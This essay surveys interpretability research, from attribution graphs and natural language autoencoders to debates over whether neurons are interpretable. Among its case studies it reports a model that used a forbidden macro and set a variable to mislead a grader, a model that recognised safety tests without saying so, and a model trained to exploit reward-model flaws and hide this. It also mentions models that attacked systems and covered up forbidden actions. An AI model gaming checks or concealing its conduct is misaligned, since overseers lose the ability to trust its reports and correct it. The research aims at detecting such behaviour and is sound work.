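Replacing features gave stronger evidence. The team ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features stood for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", so the intermediate step can determine the answer. Similar swaps with places that are not US states took stronger interventions.

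To suppress a group of features in these interventions, Lindsey and colleagues set it to a negative multiple of its usual strength, a value the model would not reach by itself. The procedure also fixes the activations in earlier layers, which guarantees that some of the changes inside the model match the graph. They therefore put the most weight on changes in the model's output. They also chose their labels and groups before they saw the results, so they could not adjust the explanation to fit.

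### Planning a rhyme

In another experiment, researchers gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it completed the couplet with a line ending in "starving rabbit". They found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began. They had expected the model to pick a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

They suppressed these features and activated one for "green", taken from a different poem. This changed the probabilities for the last word only when they did it at the line break, so features at that position influence a word several tokens later.

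The team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the transcoder may have lacked a feature for the planned word, or the model may not have planned.

### How much the graphs explain

Lindsey and colleagues' graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and the researchers estimate that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The examples are good evidence that Haiku sometimes reasons in two steps or plans a rhyme, but they don't reliably show how often it does so.

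The most serious omission is attention. Because the attention patterns are fixed, a graph can show what information a head moved, but not why it attended to one token rather than another. For example, Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it correctly completed with "DAG". The word "National" had almost no influence in the graph, and the researchers suspect that it matters mainly by shaping attention patterns.

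For some behaviours, attention is most of the explanation. Wang and colleagues' main finding about GPT-2 small explains why certain heads attend to "Mary" and not to "John". An attribution graph of the same sentence would show the model copying "Mary", but not why those heads attend to it. Wang and colleagues' analysis has nearly the opposite gap, because it leaves out the MLPs, which are what a transcoder replaces.

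An attribution graph covers a single prompt, while the GPT-2 circuit covered sentences from 15 templates. Ameisen and colleagues tried to go beyond single prompts by studying the weights between features directly. The weights were often harder to interpret than the graphs because of interference between features, but the team used them to explain how the model adds small numbers.

Other researchers soon applied the method to much smaller models. Anthropic used an open-source version of its tools to study multi-step reasoning in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, which both have fewer than 3 billion parameters. Grok 3 had more than 1,000 times as many parameters. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, hosts replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

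### Translating activations into text

In May 2026, Anthropic published *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026). Its method describes one activation at a time in ordinary language instead of producing a graph. The paper applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. If Nesov's rough guess for the Opus 4 models is right, Opus 4.6 has about 3.6 trillion parameters.

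A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model under study:

- The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a description of it, up to about 500 tokens long.
- The reconstructor is a copy that ends at the layer the activation came from. It reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation.

If $h$ is the activation, $z$ the description and $R$ the reconstructor, training minimises the average of

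$$\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, because its output is text and the error has no gradient with respect to a choice of words. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation. The more accurately the reconstructor can recover the activation from a description, the higher the reward for that description.

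A description that leaves out something important should make the activation hard to reconstruct. But a low reconstruction error doesn't show that people can read the description, because the two copies could develop a private code. In some early runs, the text became garbled even as the reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoided this by first training both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and by penalising the verbalizer for moving too far from its starting point. When they paraphrased the final descriptions, reordered them or translated them into French, the reconstruction got only slightly worse, so a private code probably carried little of the information.

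After training on the summaries alone, the autoencoders explained 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations. Further training raised this to between 60 and 80%. Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries explained a similar share, at least 65%, though the models and layers differ. The Opus 4.6 autoencoder reconstructed activations less accurately than either Haiku autoencoder, but it did best on four of five tests of whether the descriptions contained known information. The training budgets and models differed too much for these results to show an effect of size.

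Most of these autoencoders read activations two-thirds of the way through the model. The verbalizer is a full copy of the model and the reconstructor is two-thirds of one, so together they have about 1.7 times as many parameters as the model, and they cover one layer. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement stage took 1.5 days on 16 H100 chips, or 576 chip-hours, which would cost about $1,700 at $3 per chip-hour. Using the autoencoder is slow because describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would require the verbalizer to write up to 5 million tokens, the length of about 40 novels.

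### Opus 4.6 and Mythos before release

Anthropic used these descriptions while testing Opus 4.6 for release. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or other languages. The eventual language appeared in the descriptions well before the model switched to it, and the descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a non-native speaker. This led the researchers to look for and find training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

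In a second case, the researchers gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested it had worked out the answer before calling the tool. To test this, the team built an attribution graph from sparse autoencoder features. In the graph, a feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active on the original problem and outweighed the feature for the tool's 92.

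The company also used the method before releasing Claude Mythos Preview. During training, that model used a macro in a task that forbade macros, and added a variable to its code indicating that it had used none. The descriptions referred to a presumed grader and treated the variable as a way to mislead it, although the model had not written anything about misleading a grader.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also repeated the rhyming experiment on Opus 4.6. The description of the activation at the line break mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed this to "mouse", along with related words, and ran both descriptions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two reconstructed activations to the model's own activation. At sufficient strength, this removed "rabbit" from the end of the poem, but it produced the intended rhyme only about half the time, and some lines made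 little sense. Replacing the activation outright had no effect in Opus 4.6, although it worked consistently in Haiku 3.5 at the layer where the earlier study had located the planning.

### Signs that a model has recognised a test

A safety test is weaker evidence of a model's ordinary behaviour if the model recognises it as a test. Models sometimes write that they suspect a test, but they can also represent the suspicion without writing it. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations showed signs of this suspicion on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions during programming. In the second test, the model never mentioned its suspicion. The rate was below 1% for real conversations.

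To get these rates, the researchers took activations at 50 random tokens of each response. They counted a response if an automatic grader found a sign of test awareness in at least one of the 50 descriptions. Nobody can check directly whether the model recognised a test, so they looked at whether the rates changed as expected. Pushing the activations towards or away from a direction associated with testing raised or lowered the rates. Rewriting the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic never raised the rate, though several of the decreases were small enough to be noise.

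The rates are useful for comparing tests but not as absolute figures. In a simulated blackmail scenario, the descriptions showed awareness less often than the model's own text did, mainly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response several thousand tokens long. Even descriptions of tokens next to the model's written suspicion did not mention it.

### The auditing test

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the method helps find a hidden motive. They used a version of Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Its training text included invented documents about an Oxford study that described 52 odd preferences of reward models, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes. The model had learned to act on 47 of them and to hide that it did.

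An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned this model to find the common cause of its odd behaviour. Without access to the training data, the agent succeeded in 12 to 15% of attempts with a natural language autoencoder and in less than 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. Feature dictionaries did not reliably help. They had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of a biased reward model.

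This is a clear improvement over the baselines, but the agent still failed at least 85% of the time. When the agent could search the pretraining text, which contained the invented documents, searching alone worked well and the autoencoder added nothing. The choice of layer also mattered, since the output of an autoencoder for a later layer mentioned individual preferences but not reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know in advance which layer to use.

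It is also unclear whether the information in the successful descriptions came from the activations or from the verbalizer's weights. The verbalizer started as a copy of the deceptive model, so its weights already contained information about the Oxford study, and some descriptions named the study. The researchers think that training the verbalizer brought out this knowledge. The source of a clue makes little difference to an auditor, but a clue that came from the verbalizer's weights would not be a reading of the activation.

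### How a description can be wrong

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions often contained made-up details, and that these did not become rarer during training. For the rhyming prompt, one description included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, another named a chronicle that the passage did not mention.

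Claims about the general theme of a text were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. On average, removing a true claim from a description also hurt the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but this is weak evidence about any single claim. The team could test these patterns only on claims about the input text. Claims about a model's unspoken reasoning matter most for safety, but they are harder to check because nobody has an independent record of that reasoning.

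The verbalizer may also add conclusions that the activation doesn't encode. Because it is a capable language model, it could infer "Austin" from an activation that encodes only Texas and capitals, even if the original model had not yet computed that answer. Linear probes and sparse autoencoders are much simpler, so they are less able to make this kind of error.

Descriptions can also leave out information. A model trained to misbehave when it sees a secret trigger may be unable to describe the trigger, even if other methods can detect it in the activations. The researchers don't know how much information in the activations models are unable to describe.

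Activation oracles, which answer questions about activations, have similar problems. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned some of their verbalizers into oracles and found that rewording a question could shift the scores by about ten percentage points. A question also hints at an answer. A description that mentions Russian when nobody has asked about languages is stronger evidence than an oracle's "yes" to a question about Russian.

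### The Jacobian lens

A third method, the Jacobian lens, doesn't need a second language model. Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 to find the words that best express what a model represents at a middle layer. The unembedding fits only the final layer's vector, because a middle layer may represent the same concept in a different direction. The lens therefore estimates how later layers would transform the middle layer's vector.

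To do this, researchers compute the Jacobian, a matrix that gives the effect of a small change in each number of the middle layer's vector on each number of the final one. They average these matrices over many token positions. If $J$ is the average and $W_U$ the unembedding, the token scores for an activation $h$ are

$$s = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J h)$$

where norm is the model's usual rescaling before the unembedding. The highest-scoring tokens are the reading. For vectors 10,000 numbers long, $J$ has 100 million entries per layer, which is tiny compared with two copies of a large model. But the output is only a list of single tokens, and one average matrix cannot capture everything the later layers do on a particular prompt.

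Some positions also contribute very noisy matrices to the average. In October 2026, Anthropic described an improved version, the J++ lens, which sorts activations into clusters, computes a separate matrix for each cluster and combines the matrices with learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly discard the clusters that give poor readings. The new lens was better at finding intermediate concepts in the model's reasoning, though Anthropic presented this as an early result.

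Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) connects the lens to the idea that people are aware of only a small part of what their brains process, and that they can report that part and reason with it. Anthropic invited outside commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), and these include Neel Nanda's replication of some of the findings on an open model. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* concludes that the lens finds something significant and useful for safety, whether or not the comparison with a workspace holds. It also warns that it is easy to read too much into an explanation fitted to results after the fact.

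### What the newer methods leave out

The release lag fell to about zero with natural language autoencoders, because Anthropic examined Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview before releasing them. It published the finding about the macro in Mythos's system card, the report that accompanies a new model. If the rumour that Mythos has 10 trillion parameters is right, it was also among the largest models in existence, so its size ratio was about 1.

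| | Attribution graph | Natural language autoencoder | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | One prompt, all MLP layers | One activation | One activation |
| What researchers must train or compute | A transcoder with up to 30 million features | Two modified copies of the model | One matrix per layer |
| Output | Hundreds of connected features | A few paragraphs | A ranked list of tokens |
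| Shows how one step leads to the next | Partly | No | No |

The autoencoder and the lens belong to the shallowest of the four grades. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't reveal how representations combine across layers or what algorithm a model uses. The researchers needed the attribution graph to see that the model's earlier answer outweighed the rigged tool's. They found the cause of the wrong languages in the training data.

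The graph for the rigged tool was of Opus 4.6 itself, so circuit tracing is possible in at least some large models. But the graph explained only one completion, and the researchers built it only after the descriptions had given them a hypothesis. They recommend this order in general, because the descriptions are convenient for generating ideas and the methods for testing those ideas can require more resources.

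Hao's *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers* proposes a version that would close part of this gap by using the activations before and after a group of layers to describe what those layers did. Hao presents it as work in progress. Even if it succeeds, the descriptions could contain the same kinds of made-up claims, and a false claim about a computation would be harder to spot than one about a white jacket.

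### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand models completely by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. On December 3, 2026, the team announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that this was no longer its main focus. Over the previous year, it had shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards studying models at other levels of abstraction. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

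One of Lindsey's reasons is that safety work already depends on interpretability. Developers need to understand misaligned behaviour, catch it during training and use, and predict how training will affect later models.

Reading a model's written reasoning may also become less effective as a safeguard. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If models do more of their reasoning in their activations, researchers have to look there for signs of trouble.

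Lindsey also points to a growing number of incidents that need investigation. Claude and other AI models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model represented when it acted and which parts of its situation influenced it.

These reasons are about urgency and don't imply that decomposition failed. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, is harsher about the field as a whole. It says that features turned out to be vaguer than their labels, different teams got different dictionaries for the same model, and simpler methods usually did as well on practical tasks, so researchers gave up on finding one true technique. The test on harmful requests supports the claim about simpler methods. But "gave up" is too strong for Anthropic, which was still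 using sparse autoencoder features to check its readings of Opus 4.6.

The new priorities favour methods that work on the latest models at short notice, but monitoring also requires methods that use little enough compute to run constantly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider natural language autoencoders too compute-intensive to apply to every token while a large model is training. They expect that linear probes and sparse autoencoders might use little enough compute for this.

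## Open models with up to trillions of parameters: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Kimi K3

Anthropic could read the activations of Claude Opus 4.6 because it owns the model. Outside researchers need open weights for such work, and since 2025 Chinese companies have published the weights of models not much smaller than the largest closed ones. Goodfire, an American interpretability company, has studied three of them: DeepSeek R1 (671 billion parameters), Kimi K2 Thinking (1 trillion) and Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion).

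### Two dictionaries for DeepSeek R1

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that writes a long chain of thought before it answers. Later that year, Goodfire published two sparse autoencoders for R1. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* describes them as the first public ones for any model of this size. Grok 3, with 3 trillion parameters, was about 4.5 times as large as R1.

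Goodfire trained one dictionary on R1's activations for its own set of reasoning problems, and the other on activations for OpenR1-Math, a large collection of mathematical reasoning. The activations appear to come from layer 37 of the model's 61, judging by the release's name, *DeepSeek R1 SAE l37*. Goodfire's settings for the mathematics dictionary specify vectors of 7,168 numbers and four times as many features, or 28,672, with 128 active at once. That is less than a quarter of the number of features in each of Gemma Scope's larger dictionaries for one place in a model with 9 billion parameters. If the frequency rule found for Claude 3 Sonnet holds here, the dictionary mostly lacks features for anything that occurs less than once in about 29,000 tokens of mathematical text.

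Some of the features correspond to typical behaviors of reasoning models, such as backtracking, which means dropping a line of thought and trying another. Goodfire mostly experimented with steering. Strengthening a feature for division could make R1 divide instead of multiply when asked "What is 1024 times 2?". Strengthening a feature for answering quickly shortened its thinking about the meaning of life.

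R1 differed in two ways from the models Goodfire had steered before. First, steering failed at the very beginning of the chain of thought and worked only after R1 had written something like "Okay, so the user has asked a question about". More than 95% of R1's English reasoning begins with "Okay,", and Goodfire suspects that the model treats this opening as part of the prompt. Second, when researchers strengthen a feature too much, most models fixate on its topic until their text stops making sense, but R1 sometimes went back to its normal behaviour first. Goodfire guesses that reasoning training teaches a model to notice when it is confused and correct itself. If so, steering could be a less dependable way to suppress dishonesty in reasoning models, but Goodfire had not yet studied how often the effect occurs or what causes it.

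Few researchers can run R1, so Goodfire also published the texts that activate each feature most strongly. It did not report how many tokens it used to train the dictionaries, how much of the activations they reconstruct, or what share of the features people can interpret.

### An overnight run on Kimi K2 Thinking

Kimi K2 Thinking is a version of Kimi K2 that reasons before it answers. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how the company collected enough activations from the model to train a dictionary. The model runs on a node of eight chips, each holding part of the weights. Collecting activations for 3 billion tokens would take 347 days at 100 tokens per second, Goodfire's example of the speed of simple code.

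Goodfire instead modified SGLang, open-source software for serving models to many users. Training a dictionary requires only activations on existing text, and a model can process all the tokens of that text in parallel. This is faster than generating text, where each new token depends on the one before it. Goodfire recorded the residual stream just after the eight chips combined their results, so it did not have to assemble each vector from pieces. The chips copied the activations to a reserved part of their memory and kept computing while other processes moved the copies to disk.

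Each node then processed 14,000 tokens per second. With ten nodes, the whole run took

$$\frac{3\times 10^{9}}{10\times 14{,}000}\approx 21{,}400\ \text{seconds}$$

or about six hours. A single node would have needed two and a half days. The run came to about 480 chip-hours, which would cost roughly $1,400 at Erdil's price of $3 per hour. Goodfire estimated that a simpler approach would have occupied the same ten nodes for close to a week.

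The activations came from one layer and compressed to about 33 terabytes, or 11,000 bytes per token. At that rate, saving all 61 of the model's layers would take about 2 petabytes, a tenth of what Google DeepMind stored for the first Gemma Scope. A well-funded outside group can therefore afford the computing and storage to work on a model this large. The 3 billion tokens are still few for a large dictionary, since OpenAI used 40 billion for GPT-4.

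Goodfire used the finished dictionary to steer Kimi K2 Thinking's chain of thought, turning features up and down while the model wrote code. This shows that at least some features affect the model's reasoning. Goodfire did not publish which layer it used, the number of features in the dictionary, the reconstruction error or how often steering worked. OpenAI measured how much worse GPT-4 performed when it ran on reconstructions from OpenAI's dictionary, but Goodfire published no such figure for Kimi K2 Thinking. Nobody outside Goodfire can therefore tell whether its dictionary captures most of what the layer represents or only a few obvious topics.

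### The case for reading neurons directly

On October 15, 2026, Nick Cammarata, who studied InceptionV1 at OpenAI and now works at Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons have one recognisable job and that the field misread its best-known examples of superposition. He calls this a working hypothesis. Researchers train dictionaries because they believe that a model's own neurons are too tangled to study, a belief Cammarata had helped spread.

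The most famous example is the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that it also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that foxes' faces activate the neuron but a Dobermann's does not. Cammarata revised the essay on October 30 to clarify that the neuron does detect cats and cars, which share the V shape.

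The pool table and the Dobermann matter more than the cats and cars, because they test the new description on images it was not invented to explain. Without such tests, it is easy to find something that almost any set of things has in common. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic essay, imagines a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and insulin, all of which are made in Italy. The example is meant to show that a neuron can make sense in an unfamiliar way, but a determined reader could probably find a similar connection in a random list.

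Cammarata also withdraws the circuit that *Zoom In* used to introduce superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread over several dog neurons. If the network were storing the car feature there, later neurons would have to recover it from that combination. He reports that none do, and he knows of no other published circuit that fits the description.

Cammarata proposes an alternative to superposition that he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron comes to respond to inputs related to those it first detected, and then to inputs related to those. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which no longer contains "iy". These inputs may look unrelated to someone who sees only the finished neuron. In a frontier language model, Cammarata found a neuron that responded mostly to "pr" but also to web addresses in base64, the encoding that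 turned up in the dictionaries for Anthropic's one-layer model. When he decoded the addresses, they contained words with "pr", which explained why the neuron responded to them.

Knowing one of a neuron's functions is little help in guessing the others if superposition is the right account, but under recursive generalization the functions are related, and a researcher can trace the connection.

### Retraining InceptionV1 at different sizes

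Cammarata's strongest evidence comes from retraining the vision model. In the original, almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. He kept the model's size and training data the same but added architectural improvements, developed since then, that help deep layers learn. By his count, 99 to 100% of the last layer's neurons are now easy to interpret. He considers this the first non-trivial network that he mostly understands, a goal Olah listed as an open challenge in 2020.

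He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly interpretable. The small versions had coarser neurons, such as one that covers many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for particular kinds. The superposition hypothesis suggests that a network with too few neurons should instead combine unrelated features in the same neurons.

This experiment is controlled, unlike the comparison of InceptionV1 with other models, but its results conflict with those of Zimmermann and colleagues, who found no newer vision model easier to interpret than InceptionV1. The difference may come from how interpretability was tested. Zimmermann's participants had to predict a unit's response from a few example images, while Cammarata judges for himself whether a neuron makes sense, after years of practice and with better tools. He could be right about neurons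 that people who know the network less well would still find hard to interpret.

If the smallest version had 6.8 million parameters, like the original, the largest would have about 2 billion, less than a thousandth of Kimi K3's total.

### The audit of Qwen3-32B

For language models, Cammarata gives preliminary figures from Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters. About 90% of its "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

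A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. Neurons in most recent language models multiply two numbers:

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g\cdot x)\,(u\cdot x)$$

Here $x$ is the input vector, and $g$ and $u$ are the neuron's two sets of weights. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero, so the first factor, $\mathrm{SiLU}(g\cdot x)$, acts as a gate. If $g\cdot x$ is 3, the gate is 2.86, and the activation $a$ is 5.7 when $u\cdot x$ is 2 and −5.7 when it is −2. If $g\cdot x$ is −3, the same two values of $u\cdot x$ give activations of −0.28 and 0.28. The neuron then adds $a$ times a fixed output vector to the residual stream. Positive and negative activations therefore push the model in opposite directions, often on different kinds of text.

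Counting poles separately is reasonable, but it makes the result look cleaner than counting whole neurons would. A neuron that does one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative counts as two clean poles. And if 90% of poles are clean and a neuron's two poles are independent, both are clean in only 81% of neurons.

The percentage also depends on how many weak activations the auditor considers. Cammarata mentions a neuron for the Titanic whose weak activations include other voyages and steam engines. Some of its activations seemed unrelated but turned out to predict that the next word was "boat". His tool had missed this because it looked only at the preceding text. When he examined small samples more closely and counted only strong activations, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. He considers any single score a rough guide and included one because early readers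 wanted a number.

He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, and refers to a companion paper for the details. The dimensions of Kimi K3's experts imply that they contain between 250 and 300 million neurons, compared with 1.6 million in Qwen3-32B. If 2 to 4% of them could not be explained, that would be 5 to 12 million neurons, several times the total in Qwen3-32B.

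### Why 1.7% and 90% measure different things

Cammarata contrasts his audit with two discouraging results from 2023. In Anthropic's one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on an interpretability rubric, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. The other result comes from a project he had started at OpenAI. In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by their most generous measure.

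That project introduced automated neuron explanation, which researchers have since used to label both neurons and dictionary features. GPT-4 first receives passages of text with a neuron's activation on each token and generates a short explanation. It then receives only the explanation and predicts the neuron's activations on further text. A score measures how closely the predictions follow the real activations. Bills and colleagues applied this method to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

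A neuron could fail their test for reasons unrelated to superposition. GPT-4 might not have found the right explanation, or might have found it and then predicted the activations badly. The audit of Qwen3-32B used a more lenient criterion, whether a neuron has one main function, and used newer AI tools. As Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *I Can See Everything*, interpretability therefore did not jump from 1.7% to 90%.

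A better comparison uses the same model twice. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with his current tools and judged that about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons had one main meaning, which has a margin of error of about four percentage points.

| Model | Year of study | What counted as success | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 2023 | An explanation predicts the neuron's activations well | 1.7% |
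| GPT-2 XL | 2026 | The neuron has one main meaning | about 70% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2026 | The neuron pole has one main job | about 90% |

The first two rows both measure GPT-2 XL, so the entire rise from 1.7% to 70% comes from better tools and a different criterion. A difference between the models explains at most the remaining 20 points, and counting poles may account for some of those.

### The companion paper

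*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the promised technical paper, came out on November 10, and Cammarata is a co-author. Its main results are for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters, which is an eightieth of Kimi K3's size.

To check how many neurons matter at any moment, they first switched off the 92.2% of expert neurons with the weakest activations for each token. The model's loss rose by 2.9%, which is modest for such a large cut but not negligible. For comparison, 2.9% of GPT-4's log-perplexity on OpenAI's code test is 0.026, about a third of the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

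They then traced which earlier components drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped each neuron's activations by these connections. Most neurons had a single group, or one group that accounted for nearly all of the effect. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a second, rare role involving tornadoes. Connections are a better criterion than whether the texts look alike to a person, because they reflect how the model uses the neuron. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

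AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, which the team tested in several ways:

- Given a description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- The team removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that the procedure could have repaired.
- The agents used the descriptions to write texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

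The first test is lenient. "Ships" would be a poor description of a neuron that responds only to the Titanic, but it would still separate those passages from most random text. The second test is more demanding and resembles the 2023 method, but it covers only strong activations. A neuron's weaker activations are harder to predict, and the 2.9% rise in loss suggests that together they contribute something.

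### Whether larger models have simpler neurons

Cammarata expects interpretability to become easier as models grow, because each neuron in a larger network can have a narrower function, which is easier to recognise. Each neuron that researchers understand also limits what its neighbours could plausibly be doing, as in a crossword, so the work should speed up as it proceeds. He suggests that understanding the whole network may even be easier than understanding only the parts that matter for safety, because a concept such as deception probably consists of many smaller pieces that would be hard to identify in isolation.

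His colleague Thomas Fel shares this expectation. Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that Goodfire has used probes to discourage models from cheating during training and is betting that larger models have cleaner internal concepts. So far it has tried the technique only on models about one three-hundredth the size of frontier systems.

The retrained versions of InceptionV1 were legible at every size, so size did not hurt legibility, but this does not show that it helped much. Qwen3-32B did better than GPT-2 XL, but size may not explain the difference, because the two also differ in their training data and type of neuron.

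*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. The researchers measured how many neurons each model must keep for each token so that the loss rises by no more than 2.9%. In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs is about 20 times as high.

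| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

At one second per neuron, going through Gemma 3 27B's 286,000 neurons for a single token would take 79 hours. Narrower neurons could therefore be easier to label but make a complete explanation of the model's output longer.

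The same researchers questioned how well Goodfire's sparsity figure generalises. Every token in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B passes through a shared expert, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. Counting the shared expert raises the share of active neurons kept under Goodfire's rule from 7.8% to about 18%, or to 12% if all the neurons are ranked together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective partly because the router sends each expert similar tokens.

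The results in this post don't fully support its title. A model could use 286,000 neurons per token even if every one of them had a single, obvious function. The researchers have announced a separate study to test Cammarata's 90% figure.

### Objections and answers

An OpenAI employee who posts as roon thought people might remember the essay as a major moment in scientific history, but many interpretability researchers were calmer. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks Cammarata defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and several of the examples still look polysemantic to him.

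Cammarata concedes in the essay that the number depends on what counts as one thing, but does not think this is very important. In his view, a neuron with two or three related meanings is still a useful unit, and what matters is why the meanings ended up together. That answers the objection only if people can see the relation without already knowing what it is. Nobody would guess "do it yourself" from "iy" without seeing the step in between, and an auditor might miss a dangerous behaviour at the end of a similar chain.

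Work from Anthropic gives Cammarata some independent support. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, but in both cases the neuron promotes the word "John". A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

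*Circuit Tracing* and similar work replaced neurons with transcoder features, but *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) finds that many of these features duplicate individual neurons, and that a neuron's strongest activations are about as interpretable as a transcoder's. The remaining features vary from one training run to the next, which suggests that some are artifacts of the method. But they also represent many interpretable concepts that have no neuron of their own, so a catalogue of neurons would omit them.

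In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks what texts Goodfire used, and argues that explanations are most valuable when a model is given unfamiliar input. testingthewaters proposes trying nonsense, jailbreaks, system prompts, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. A neuron that looks simple on ordinary text may do something else on these inputs. The 2.9% rise in loss has the same weakness as OpenAI's 10% figure for GPT-4, since an average over common text can hide a large failure on rare text.

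### Labelled neurons and explained computations

A label describes when a neuron is active or what it contributes, but not how the model combines it with other neurons. In the addition network, one could correctly label 433 of the 512 neurons with the frequency each responds to and still not know that the network adds numbers by rotation. Nanda raises the same problem for safety in Hindustan Times, where he suggests that a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with one for socks. Correct labels for the two neurons would not reveal that plan.

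By this standard, an atlas of labelled neurons belongs in the same grade as a feature dictionary. One advantage of the atlas is that researchers don't have to train a second network, which for full coverage could be many times larger than the model. Another is that a full set of neurons leaves no reconstruction error, because neurons are the model's own parts, so any gaps are in the descriptions, where researchers can look for them.

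Researchers can also trace circuits using neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, 2026) found that about 100 MLP neurons are enough to control whether a model makes verbs agree with their subjects. They also traced how a model gets from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, two steps that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku using a transcoder with 30 million features. Small groups of neurons encoded the intermediate steps, and changing them changed the answer.

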